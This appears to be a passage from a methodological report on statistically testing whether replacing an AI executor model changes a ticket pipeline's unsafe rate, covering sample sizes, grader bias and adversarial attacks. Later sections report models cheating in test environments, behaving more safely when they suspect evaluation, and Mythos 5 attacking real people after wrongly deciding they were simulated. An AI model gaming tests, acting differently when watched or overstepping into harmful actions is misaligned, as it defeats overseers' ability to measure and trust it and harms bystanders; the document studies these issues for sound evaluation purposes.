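Suppose the tester uses only adversarial tickets, the old executor is unsafe in 10% of runs, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 15%. Let the true difference vary between tickets with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that $\sigma_d^2 = 0.01$, and let $w_A = 0.06$ and $w_B = 0.08$.

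The tester wants a test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means that a real rise of five points would give a significant result 80% of the time. For this, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 keep false alarms down to 5%, and another 0.84 make a real effect cross the threshold often enough. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference to detect, the number of tickets is

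$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\sigma_d^2 + (w_A + w_B)/R\right)}{\Delta^2}.$$

With one run per ticket, $N \approx 7.85 \times 0.15 / 0.0025$, or about 470. With five runs, $N \approx 7.85 \times 0.038 / 0.0025$, or about 119.

| Runs per ticket with each executor | Tickets needed | Total runs with each executor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 471 | 471 |
| 2 | 251 | 502 |
| 5 | 119 | 595 |
| 10 | 75 | 750 |
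| Unlimited | 31 | Unlimited |

Running each ticket five times instead of once cuts the number of tickets needed by three quarters but raises the total number of runs by about a quarter. This is usually worthwhile, because someone has to write each ticket, set up its files and accounts, and check that the scoring rule works on it. The last row is a theoretical limit. The formula relies on averages being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with 31 tickets. So few tickets would also leave out many kinds of request.

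Pairing greatly reduces the number of tickets needed in this example. If the tester gave each executor its own set of tickets, the variance of $a_i$ plus the variance of $b_i$ would replace $\sigma_d^2$. That sum is 0.0775, compared with 0.01 for $\sigma_d^2$, so each executor would need about 331 tickets instead of 119, with five runs per ticket.

The conventional 80% power may be too low for safety. It leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a five-point increase, and a missed increase probably does the company more harm than a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives conversion factors for higher power. At a fixed sample size, the smallest detectable effect is 1.16 times as large at 90% power as at 80%, and 1.29 times as large at 95%. To detect the same five-point increase, the tester needs about 160 tickets at 90% power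 and about 198 at 95%.

The choice of $\Delta$ matters even more, because halving it quadruples the number of tickets needed. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends using the smallest difference that would change the decision. Jarmak also warns against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, because this mostly restates the p-value.

### Estimating the inputs

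The tester doesn't know $\sigma_d^2$, $w_A$ or $w_B$ beforehand, so a small pilot has to supply them. One run per ticket is not enough, because a single unsafe run could come from a ticket that always goes wrong or from one that rarely does. With $R$ runs and an observed share $\hat a_i$ of unsafe ones, an unbiased estimate of $w_A$ is the average over tickets of

$$\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat a_i(1-\hat a_i),$$

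and likewise for $w_B$. To estimate $\sigma_d^2$, the tester takes the variance of the observed differences and subtracts $(w_A + w_B)/R$. For example, if a pilot with three runs per ticket gives a variance of 0.060 and $w_A + w_B = 0.14$, the estimate is $0.060 - 0.047 = 0.013$. A small pilot can easily be off by a factor of two, so the tester should add a margin.

Jarmak describes a comparison on five coding tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 after a single run. Most of that lead came from one task, where the difference was 0.300. After three runs per configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. Jarmak treats three runs as a workable minimum.

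Lowering the temperature is not a good way to save runs. Miller shows with a simple example that it can turn noise, which repeated runs would average out, into differences between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce. Suppose an executor makes one yes-or-no decision per ticket and has a 30% chance of choosing the unsafe action. At temperature zero it would always choose the safe one, and the tester would record a risk of zero.

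The tester also has to decide what counts as a separate ticket. If someone produces 200 tickets by putting different names into 20 templates, the real $N$ may be closer to 20. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and treated the set as 30 independent items, not 180.

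### The same tickets or new ones?

Two studies seem to support opposite advice about repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' results varied between runs, then used that variation to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. Each run is a full pass through all 500 problems. The table shows the number of runs needed per agent for 80% power at the 5% significance level, using the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed.

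| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting two points takes nine passes, or 4,500 attempts with each agent. Detecting one point takes 36 passes, or 18,000 attempts.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much less benefit from repetition. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. They calculated the ratio of the variance of one model's score from a single run to its variance with unlimited runs. This ratio is $1 + w/\sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance across problems in the model's true success rate. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the median ratio was 1.34 and the maximum 1.71. Repetition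 could therefore narrow a confidence interval by about 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, models passed or failed about 80% of the problems in all five runs, so there was little noise to average out.

The results are compatible because they concern different targets. Bjarnason and colleagues wanted to know which agent is better on those 500 problems. For a fixed set of tasks, the spread of true differences is not a source of error, so the formula drops $\sigma_d^2$ and becomes $(w_A + w_B)/(NR)$, which the tester can make as small as they like by adding runs. Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to a model's performance on new problems of the same kind, where the choice of problems adds error that more runs can't remove. *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, calls these two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Two models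 can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Suppose the tester in the worked example has only 30 tickets. About 15 runs per ticket would be enough to detect a five-point difference on those 30. Detecting that difference for tickets in general with 80% power would take at least 31 tickets, even with unlimited runs. The company cares about next month's tickets, so it should normally plan for tickets in general. A null swap only has to show that the test gives stable results, so it should be planned for the fixed set.

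Confusing the two targets can make an interval too narrow or too wide. Zhou and colleagues calculated that pooling all the runs as though each were a separate problem typically gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

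The 23% limit applies to one model's score, which varies across problems because some are much harder than others. Much of that variation cancels in a paired comparison, so the limit doesn't carry over directly to a swap test. The corresponding ratio in the worked example is $1 + 0.14/0.01 = 15$, so repetition could narrow the interval by up to 74%. This assumes the two executors have trouble with mostly the same tickets. If their weaknesses overlapped less and $\sigma_d^2$ were 0.05, the tester would need about 245 tickets at five runs each, and 157 even with unlimited runs.

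Some paired comparisons gain little from repeating each measurement. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how scores changed over 27 independent sequences of scaffold revisions, at an average cost of $671 each. The smallest mean change this design could detect was about 6.4 to 6.7 points. Unlimited repeats of each measurement would have lowered that only to about 5.9, because results varied so much between sequences.

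Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had a single task, so all their precision came from repeated runs. They estimate that it would take about 21 runs per model to detect the improvement they saw from the larger model, and 39 to 113 runs per agent to detect the differences they saw between agents. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 of the standard deviation between runs. Hundreds of runs had given a precise estimate of the advantage on one year's flights, but that estimate did not predict its size well on the later year's flights.

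Cost can help decide between more tickets and more runs. For a fixed budget, the most precise number of runs per ticket is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{w_A + w_B}{\sigma_d^2} \cdot \frac{c_t}{c_r}},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of creating a ticket and $c_r$ the cost of running both executors on it once. Zhou and colleagues give this formula for a single model, and the version here adapts it to a paired difference. In the worked example, five runs are about right if a ticket costs slightly less than twice as much as a pair of runs. On their benchmark, a problem would have to cost about 88 times as much as a run to justify five.

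A company with a large existing set of tickets may want to run only part of it, but there is no standard fraction it can safely borrow from another benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed published results to find how much of a benchmark was enough to show which of two agents did better on all of it. Huang required few wrong conclusions, a fair mix of task types, and no more than a quarter of comparisons left undecided. Meeting these requirements took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, even 95% was not enough.

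### Rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a test may never produce one. If an executor's true unsafe rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no unsafe result in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 runs with no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful runs could still be about 0.3%. For a company that handles 50,000 tickets a year, that would be about 150 harmful runs a year.

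Even this limit is too optimistic if the runs come from 200 tickets with five runs each, and all five runs of a ticket always agree. The limit is then $3/200$, or 1.5%. To find rare harms with a fixed number of runs, it is better to run many different tickets once each than fewer tickets five times each.

Comparing two rare rates is even harder. To tell a rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, with 80% power and one run per ticket, the tester would need about 23,500 runs with each executor. Few companies will do that for a routine upgrade. It is more practical to use frozen-state replay from dangerous moments, or to count the dangerous actions the executor proposes. Both make the events common enough to compare. But to convert the result into incidents per year, the tester has to know how often those situations arise in practice.

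### Showing that an increase is small

If a test finds no significant increase, the new executor may be as safe as the old one, or the test may be too small to detect the difference. As Jarmak writes, "Insufficient resolution is not evidence that the systems are equal." With Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, a tester could reliably detect a change in refusal rate only if it was at least 11 to 23 percentage points, and so could have missed a model that complied with an extra 10% of harmful requests.

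Equivalence testing, which Gringras used to compare scaffolds, avoids this mistake by combining two tests against a margin $m$, each at the 5% level. One has to rule out an increase of $m$ or more, and the other a decrease of $m$ or more. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% test.

The company has no objection to a safer executor, so it needs to rule out only the increase. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the true increase is $\Delta$, the number of tickets for 80% power is

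$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\left(\sigma_d^2 + (w_A + w_B)/R\right)}{(m - \Delta)^2}.$$

Suppose both executors are unsafe in 10% of runs, with $w_A = w_B = 0.06$ and the same $\sigma_d^2$ as before. With five runs per ticket, a margin of five points requires about 84 tickets, and a margin of two points requires about 526. If the new executor is actually one point worse, the two-point margin requires about 2,100, because the true difference is then only one point below the limit. A company that can't run enough tickets for a strict margin should either openly accept a wider one or acknowledge that the test can't settle the question.

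The new executor passes if the whole 90% interval is below the margin and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided, and the company should agree before the test what to do in that case. Keeping the old executor while running more tickets seems sensible, unless the provider is about to withdraw the old one.

A passing result applies only to the settings the tester used. Kaplan trained versions of one small model on medical advice and measured how often they declined options that would give them more resources or autonomy. With reasoning on, a version trained on 75% subtly harmful data declined 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more. That result would pass a test with a five-point margin. With reasoning off, the same version declined 30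 points less often. If the company sometimes turns reasoning off to save money, it needs to test that setting too.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who tries three substitutes in each of three roles makes nine comparisons with the baseline. If none of the substitutes made any difference and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or about 37%. Testing five kinds of harm separately for each substitute would give 45 comparisons and about two false alarms on average.

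The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five main hypotheses and required each p-value to be below 0.01. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/k$ for $k$ tests, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.017 for all three, so only the smallest is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. With nine comparisons under Bonferroni, the worked example needs about 199 tickets instead of 119.

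These corrections reduce false alarms but miss more real increases, which is a problem if the tester treats "not significant" as a pass. Non-inferiority tests avoid this problem, and they need no correction if a new executor has to pass on every kind of harm. An executor that exceeds the margin on even one kind has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many tests there are. Extra tests only make it harder for a safe executor to pass. But a company that tries ten candidates and installs any that passes does need a correction. If all ten were exactly at the margin and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

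All nine comparisons also use the same baseline runs, so an unusually lucky baseline would make every substitute look worse. Running the baseline more often than each substitute helps. A common rule is to multiply the baseline runs by the square root of the number of comparisons, so here by three. With 15 baseline runs and five runs of each substitute per ticket, the worked example needs about 94 tickets instead of 119, before any correction.

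### Counting configurations

With four models available for three roles, a one-at-a-time design tests the baseline and then three substitutes for each role, which takes $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$ configurations. Trying every combination takes $4^3 = 64$. A design with 16 configurations can cover every pair of models across any two roles. The table shows this design for models W, X, Y and Z, and each cell gives the reviewer to use with that planner and executor.

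| | Executor W | Executor X | Executor Y | Executor Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner W** | W | X | Y | Z |
| **Planner X** | X | Y | Z | W |
| **Planner Y** | Y | Z | W | X |
| **Planner Z** | Z | W | X | Y |

Each planner is paired exactly once with each executor, and each reviewer is paired exactly once with each planner and each executor. This takes at least 16 combinations, because there are 16 planner-executor pairs.

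At 1,000 runs per configuration, the three designs take 10,000, 16,000 and 64,000 runs. They also differ in what they can estimate.

Replacing one model at a time estimates the effect of each substitute while the baseline models fill the other roles. As Jarmak points out for experiments that remove a component, the result holds only for the configuration tested. For example, when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced a smaller model with a larger one in three coding agents, the score rose by 0.0152 in one agent and by 0.0055 in another.

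The 16-configuration design estimates the average effect of each model in each role, across a variety of partners. Each executor appears in four configurations, so 250 runs per configuration would give 1,000 runs for each executor and only 4,000 in total. But these averages are reliable only if a model's effect in one role depends little on the models in the other roles. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an unusually bad combination of planner and executor for a bad reviewer. Testing all 64 configurations can separate the effects of single models, pairs and triples.

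The 16-configuration design is a small example of a covering array, which software testers use when a program has too many combinations of settings to try them all. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker) describes pairwise testing, in which every pair of values appears in at least one test. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. With five roles and four models, the full set has 1,024 configurations, but 16 can still cover every pair, the same number that a one-at-a-time design needs.

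Studies of real failures support testing small combinations of conditions. One ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who varied only one of those settings might never have found the problem. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that failures in many kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. If no fault needs more than $n$ conditions, testing every combination of $n$ conditions is effectively as good as testing everything. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise testing could have found between 50% and 97% of faults. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables.

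This evidence only partly applies to agent pipelines. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to variables with a small set of discrete values, and to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The choice among four models meets the first condition, but an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the sequence of events. A software fault also usually appears whenever its conditions occur, so one test per combination may find it. But a bad combination of models might only raise the unsafe rate from 5% to 12%, which would take many runs to detect.

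The pairs design is still useful for finding combinations to test further. Suppose the pipeline is unsafe in 20% of runs with planner X, executor Y and reviewer Z, and in about 5% with every other configuration in the table. None of the three models explains the higher rate alone, since each appears in three other configurations with the lower rate. The cause could be any of the three pairs, or all three models together. To find out, the tester can run three more configurations, each replacing a different model with W. If the rate stays at 20% when W replaces the reviewer, the problem is the pairing of planner X with executor Y. If the rate falls in all three configurations, the problem probably requires all three models.

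### What a few substitutes show about future models

Even the full set of 64 configurations covers only four models. A company that wants to know whether its reviewer will work with whatever executor it installs next year is generalising to new models as well as new tickets. The number of substitute models is therefore also a sample size, and it is usually very small.

Suppose the tester tries three new executors and measures changes in the unsafe rate of −3, +1 and +5 percentage points, with negligible sampling error. The average is +1 and the standard deviation is 4. If the three were a random sample from a population of executors with normally distributed effects, a 95% interval for the average effect would run from about −9 to +11 points. The 95% range for the next executor's effect would be wider, from about −19 to +21 points. More tickets or runs would not narrow either range. With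 ten executors that had the same average and standard deviation, the range for the next executor would still be about −8 to +10 points.

Good results from a few substitutes are also limited evidence. If three out of three pass, as many as 63% of such models could still fail, because if only 37% would pass, three in a row would do so about 5% of the time. If ten out of ten pass, as many as 26% could still fail.

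These calculations assume that the substitutes are independent draws, and they rarely are. Testers tend to choose models that are cheap or already available through the company's provider, which often means several from the same family. Models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, so their effects on safety may be similar too. If the correlation between the effects of models in one family is $\rho$, then $M$ of them provide about as much information about models in general as

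$$\frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With four models and $\rho = 0.7$, that is 1.3. Two models from different developers, with uncorrelated effects, would be more informative.

Choosing substitutes from several developers, sizes and release dates therefore helps, but next year's models will not be a random sample from this year's. A developer may change how it trains models to refuse requests, or release a model that handles tools in a new way. The company will have to test each new executor before installing it. It can reuse the tickets and the scoring rule, so later tests should cost much less than the first.

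## Can the tasks, the grader or the test setting favour one model?

Reusing old tickets and an old scoring rule saves work, but they may suit one executor better than the other. If they do, a tester can hold every setting fixed, run thousands of tasks and still get a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. More runs don't remove this bias, because it affects all of them.

### Attacks developed against the old model

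People usually write adversarial tickets by trying many versions of an attack on the pipeline and keeping the ones that work. If the old executor was in the pipeline at the time, the tickets they kept exploit its weaknesses.

Some of those weaknesses are due to chance, since a ticket that made the old executor go wrong once may rarely do so again. As with a replay, the tester therefore has to rerun the old executor on the selected tickets instead of relying on the runs used to select them.

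Fresh runs don't remove the whole bias, because some attacks really do work better on one model than on another. Suppose the tester develops one set of attacks against each executor, then runs both executors on both sets:

| Attacks developed against | Old executor unsafe | New executor unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old executor | 40% | 12% |
| New executor | 15% | 38% |

An attacker who can adapt to whichever executor the company uses would succeed 40% of the time against the old one and 38% against the new one, a difference of only 2 points. Testing with only the first set would make the new executor seem 28 points safer. The bias can also favour the old executor, for example if the company rewrote its prompts each time that executor failed a ticket and so fitted it to the test.

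In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both alone and inside five scaffolds built for scientific work. They mainly studied how a scaffold affects a given model, but their results also show what happens when only the model changes. Every system received the same fixed requests and attacks that an automated search had adapted to that system. A request counted as unsafe if at least one of three replies was harmful.

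| Change of model | Unsafe rate, fixed requests | Unsafe rate, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, no scaffold | 2% → 4% | 56% → 2% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, in CACTUS | 4% → 8% | 36% → 60% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6-Luna, no scaffold | 2% → 4% | 56% → 2% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6-Luna, in STELLA | 2% → 2% | 62% → 30% |

Without a scaffold, GPT-5.5 looks slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the fixed requests and far better on the adapted attacks. In the CACTUS scaffold, it looks worse on both. In STELLA, the fixed requests show no difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6-Luna because both models score close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeed about half as often against GPT-6-Luna, a fall of 32 points. With 50 requests, the 95% interval for that fall is about 13 to 51 points, so there is probably a real difference that the fixed requests missed.

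That interval doesn't include variation between searches. Lee and colleagues ran each search only once because of the computing cost, and a second search might have found better attacks. A low success rate can therefore reflect a poor search rather than a safe model. The search succeeded on one of the 50 requests with GPT-5.5 alone, but on between 19 and 30 when the same model was inside a scaffold. Either the scaffolds make the model much easier to attack, or the search on the model alone happened to go badly.

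Equal unsafe rates can also come from different behaviour. On the fixed requests in STELLA, a keyword detector found explicit refusals in 95% of GPT-5.2's replies but only 43% of GPT-6-Luna's. The rest of GPT-6-Luna's replies may have been harmless answers, refusals that the detector missed, or failed attempts to help, which may also have happened with Gemma 4 on split requests.

The best remedy is to run the same search against both executors, with the same number of attempts, and then test both on all the attacks it finds. The company would need to run a new search each time it considers a new model, and several if it wants to know how much searches vary. A cheaper option is to develop the attacks against a third model from another developer. This isn't designed to favour either executor, but the attacks may work better on whichever one is more like the third model.

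### Agents that search for differences

A tester can also get a language model to look for tickets on which two executors behave differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes such a "diffing agent" in an informal research update. The agent writes its own prompts and receives up to five replies to each from both models. It has at most ten rounds to form a hypothesis, check it and write a report. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The team ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

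The agents can find differences that no one had thought to test for. For example, they reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with potentially unsafe requests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused them all with the same stock phrase. For the ticket pipeline, the agents would write tickets instead of questions and read the logs of each executor's actions.

As a kind of null swap, the team had the agents compare two copies of the same model, and they seldom reported a difference. When the team gave one copy a hidden instruction, such as replying in French to short prompts, the agents were better at identifying the changed behaviour (replying in French) than its trigger (short prompts). The agents can also miss important differences. When they compared a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female with the original model, they reported several differences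 that held up to spot checks, but never that assumption. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a new executor is safe.

Any difference the search finds is unconfirmed, because it could be due to chance. Suppose two executors are equally safe, and each is unsafe in 20% of runs on every kind of ticket. An agent tries 50 kinds and runs each executor five times on each. On any one kind, there is about a 2% chance that the new executor will be unsafe at least three more times than the old one. Over 50 kinds, the agent should expect about one such case, and the chance of at least one is about two in three. If one occurs, the agent would report that the new executor is at least 60 percentage points worse on that kind of ticket, although the true difference is zero.

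Even when the difference is real, the search will tend to exaggerate it, because the cases with the largest measured differences are partly those where luck widened the gap. The tester should therefore estimate the difference again using only fresh runs. If the true rates were 20% and 60%, about 20 new runs with each executor would usually be enough to confirm the difference, but a smaller one would take more. The tester also needs new tickets of the same kind, since an odd detail in the original may have caused the difference. Google DeepMind's team expects that using separate agents for the search and the confirmation would substantially reduce false reports.

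Confirmed cases still don't belong in the overall unsafe rate. The agent chose them because the executors differ on them, so they can't show how often the executors will differ in the company's ordinary work.

### How much depends on the grader

Code can check some parts of the ticket pipeline's scoring rule, such as whether a file left the company. It is harder to judge whether a ticket authorised a deletion, and many testers use a language model for that.

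If the grader makes the same mistakes with both executors, the comparison mostly survives. Let $t$ be the share of unsafe runs that the grader catches and $f$ the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. An executor with a true unsafe rate of $u$ will then have a measured rate of $tu + f(1-u)$, and the measured difference between two executors will be

$$(t - f)(u' - u).$$

This is smaller than the true difference, but it has the same sign as long as the grader does better than chance. This may not hold if $f$ depends on the executor. Suppose both executors are unsafe in 4% of runs and the grader catches every case. It wrongly flags 2% of the old executor's safe runs but 6% of the new one's, because the new one writes long explanations of the risks it avoided. The measured rates are then 5.9% and 9.8%, a difference of almost four points that comes entirely from the grader.

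In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how often four executors complied with harmful requests with and without a planner, using GPT-4o mini as the grader. To check how much the choice of grader mattered, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 898 of the same outputs.

A common measure of agreement between graders is Cohen's kappa,

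$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The Claude and Gemini graders agreed on 83.2% of outputs, which sounds high. But both labelled most outputs as not complying, so they would have agreed on about 62% by chance, and κ was 0.56. For GPT-4o mini and Gemini κ was 0.51, and for GPT-4o mini and Claude only 0.36.

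The choice of grader changes which executor looks safer:

| Executor | Unsafe rate, GPT-4o mini grading | Claude Haiku 4.5 grading | Gemini 2.5 Flash grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.7% | 19.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 45.2% | 26.7% | 33.6% |

If a company replaced the GPT executor with the Gemini one, the measured unsafe rate would fall by 18 points with the GPT grader, fall by 3 with the Claude grader, and rise by 1 with the Gemini grader. Replacing GPT with DeepSeek would lower the measured rate slightly with the GPT grader but raise it by seven or eight points with either of the others. The Claude executor complied least with all three graders' scoring.

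The study also measured whether executors comply more when a harmful request resembles routine work. The GPT executor's compliance rate rose by 26.7 points with the GPT grader and 23.3 with the Gemini grader, but fell by 3.3 points with the Claude grader. These figures are imprecise because they come from one run of each of 30 scenarios. But all three graders scored the same outputs, so chance variation in the outputs can't explain why their results differ. For the DeepSeek executor, with three runs per scenario, the increase was between 13.3 and 15.6 points with every grader. Some conclusions therefore hold when the grader changes, but a tester can't tell which ones without trying another grader.

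### Graders from the same family

A grader may be lenient towards models from its own family. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a direct check for this, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated transcripts measurably more favourably when told that Claude had written them. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Hiding the executor's name from the grader takes almost no effort and removes this bias, but the grader might still react to a familiar style.

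In the table, for any two of the three graders, each was stricter, relative to the other, with its own family's executor, which doesn't fit simple favouritism. GPT-4o mini, for example, was both an executor and the main grader, and its grades differed most from the other graders' on its own outputs, which it graded much more harshly. This pattern comes from one data set and has no known cause, so a tester shouldn't assume that graders are harsher on their own family and correct for that.

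Errors shared by the grader and the tested model are probably a more serious problem than favouritism. If an executor misreads a ticket as authorising a deletion, a grader built on the same model may well make the same mistake, and the test will miss the harm. Using several graders helps only if they differ. Lee and colleagues combined three graders, but all three were GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models under test. These graders could recognise harmful replies from GPT-5.5, since they flagged 60% of the requests when it ran in CACTUS, but three copies of one model can do little to correct each other's mistakes.

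### Checking the grader by hand

People have to settle some of these disagreements. Liu and colleagues had two people label 20 outputs, and the two agreed on a clear verdict for 14. The main grader got 12 of those right and a simple keyword search got seven. The grader's accuracy was therefore 86% in this sample, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. In a second sample of 20 outputs, all from the GPT executor, the grader and the human labels agreed on 15. In the other five, the grader had counted instructions for a harmful action as compliance, although the executor hadn't carried anything out. These checks are enough to justify preferring the grader to the keyword search, but far too small to show whether the grader judges different executors by the same standard.

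To check whether the grader favours one model, the tester needs human labels for runs from both executors, including runs the grader called safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its automated cheating detector on cases that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. It still reports the detector's results as lower bounds.

In the running example, a person could read all 130 runs scored as unsafe, plus 200 randomly chosen runs from each executor that were scored as safe. At five minutes a log, that would take about 44 hours. If the person found no missed harm in the old executor's 200, up to 1.5% of its 960 runs scored as safe, or about 14, could still be unsafe. That is a lot compared with the 40 that the grader scored as unsafe. It would take less reading to have a second grader from another developer score every run, and then have a person read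 only the runs on which the two graders disagree. But this won't find mistakes that both graders make.

### Executors that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects that someone is testing it. Suppose two executors are each unsafe in 10% of runs when they suspect nothing and 2% when they do. The old one suspects a test in a quarter of the runs and the new one in three quarters, so their measured unsafe rates are

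$$0.25 \times 2\% + 0.75 \times 10\% = 8\%, \qquad 0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 4\%.$$

The new executor seems twice as safe. If neither suspects anything when it handles real tickets, both will be unsafe 10% of the time.

Models differ in how often awareness of a test affects their choices. Anthropic's November 2026 test report on Claude Mythos 5.2 includes scores for how far this awareness affected the model, based partly on its internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's report barely estimates whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

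UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure is higher than Anthropic's partly because it includes every such run, whether or not the thought affected what the model did.

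A small experiment suggests how much the test setting can affect the measured result of a swap. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. After peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. The added line doubled the apparent benefit of upgrading, from 23 percentage points to 46. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is probably relevant to Mythos 5.2 as well. However, it comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

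A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what it was testing moved the results substantially in opposite directions. So two executors that are equally suspicious could still react differently if they have different ideas about what the tester wants.

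Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the cause. Similarly, a company that upgrades its executor and sees the unsafe rate fall can't tell from that alone whether the new model is safer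 or recognised the test.

### Measuring the effect of suspicion

The tester could count the remarks about being tested in each executor's reasoning, but the count can be misleading. Anthropic reports that awareness in Mythos 5 was "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, describes a rise of about 30% in such remarks compared with Opus 4.6. Most of the rise came from more refusals and a different way of phrasing them, not from a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Comparing only the runs without such remarks could also be misleading, because the remaining runs may cover different tickets for each executor.

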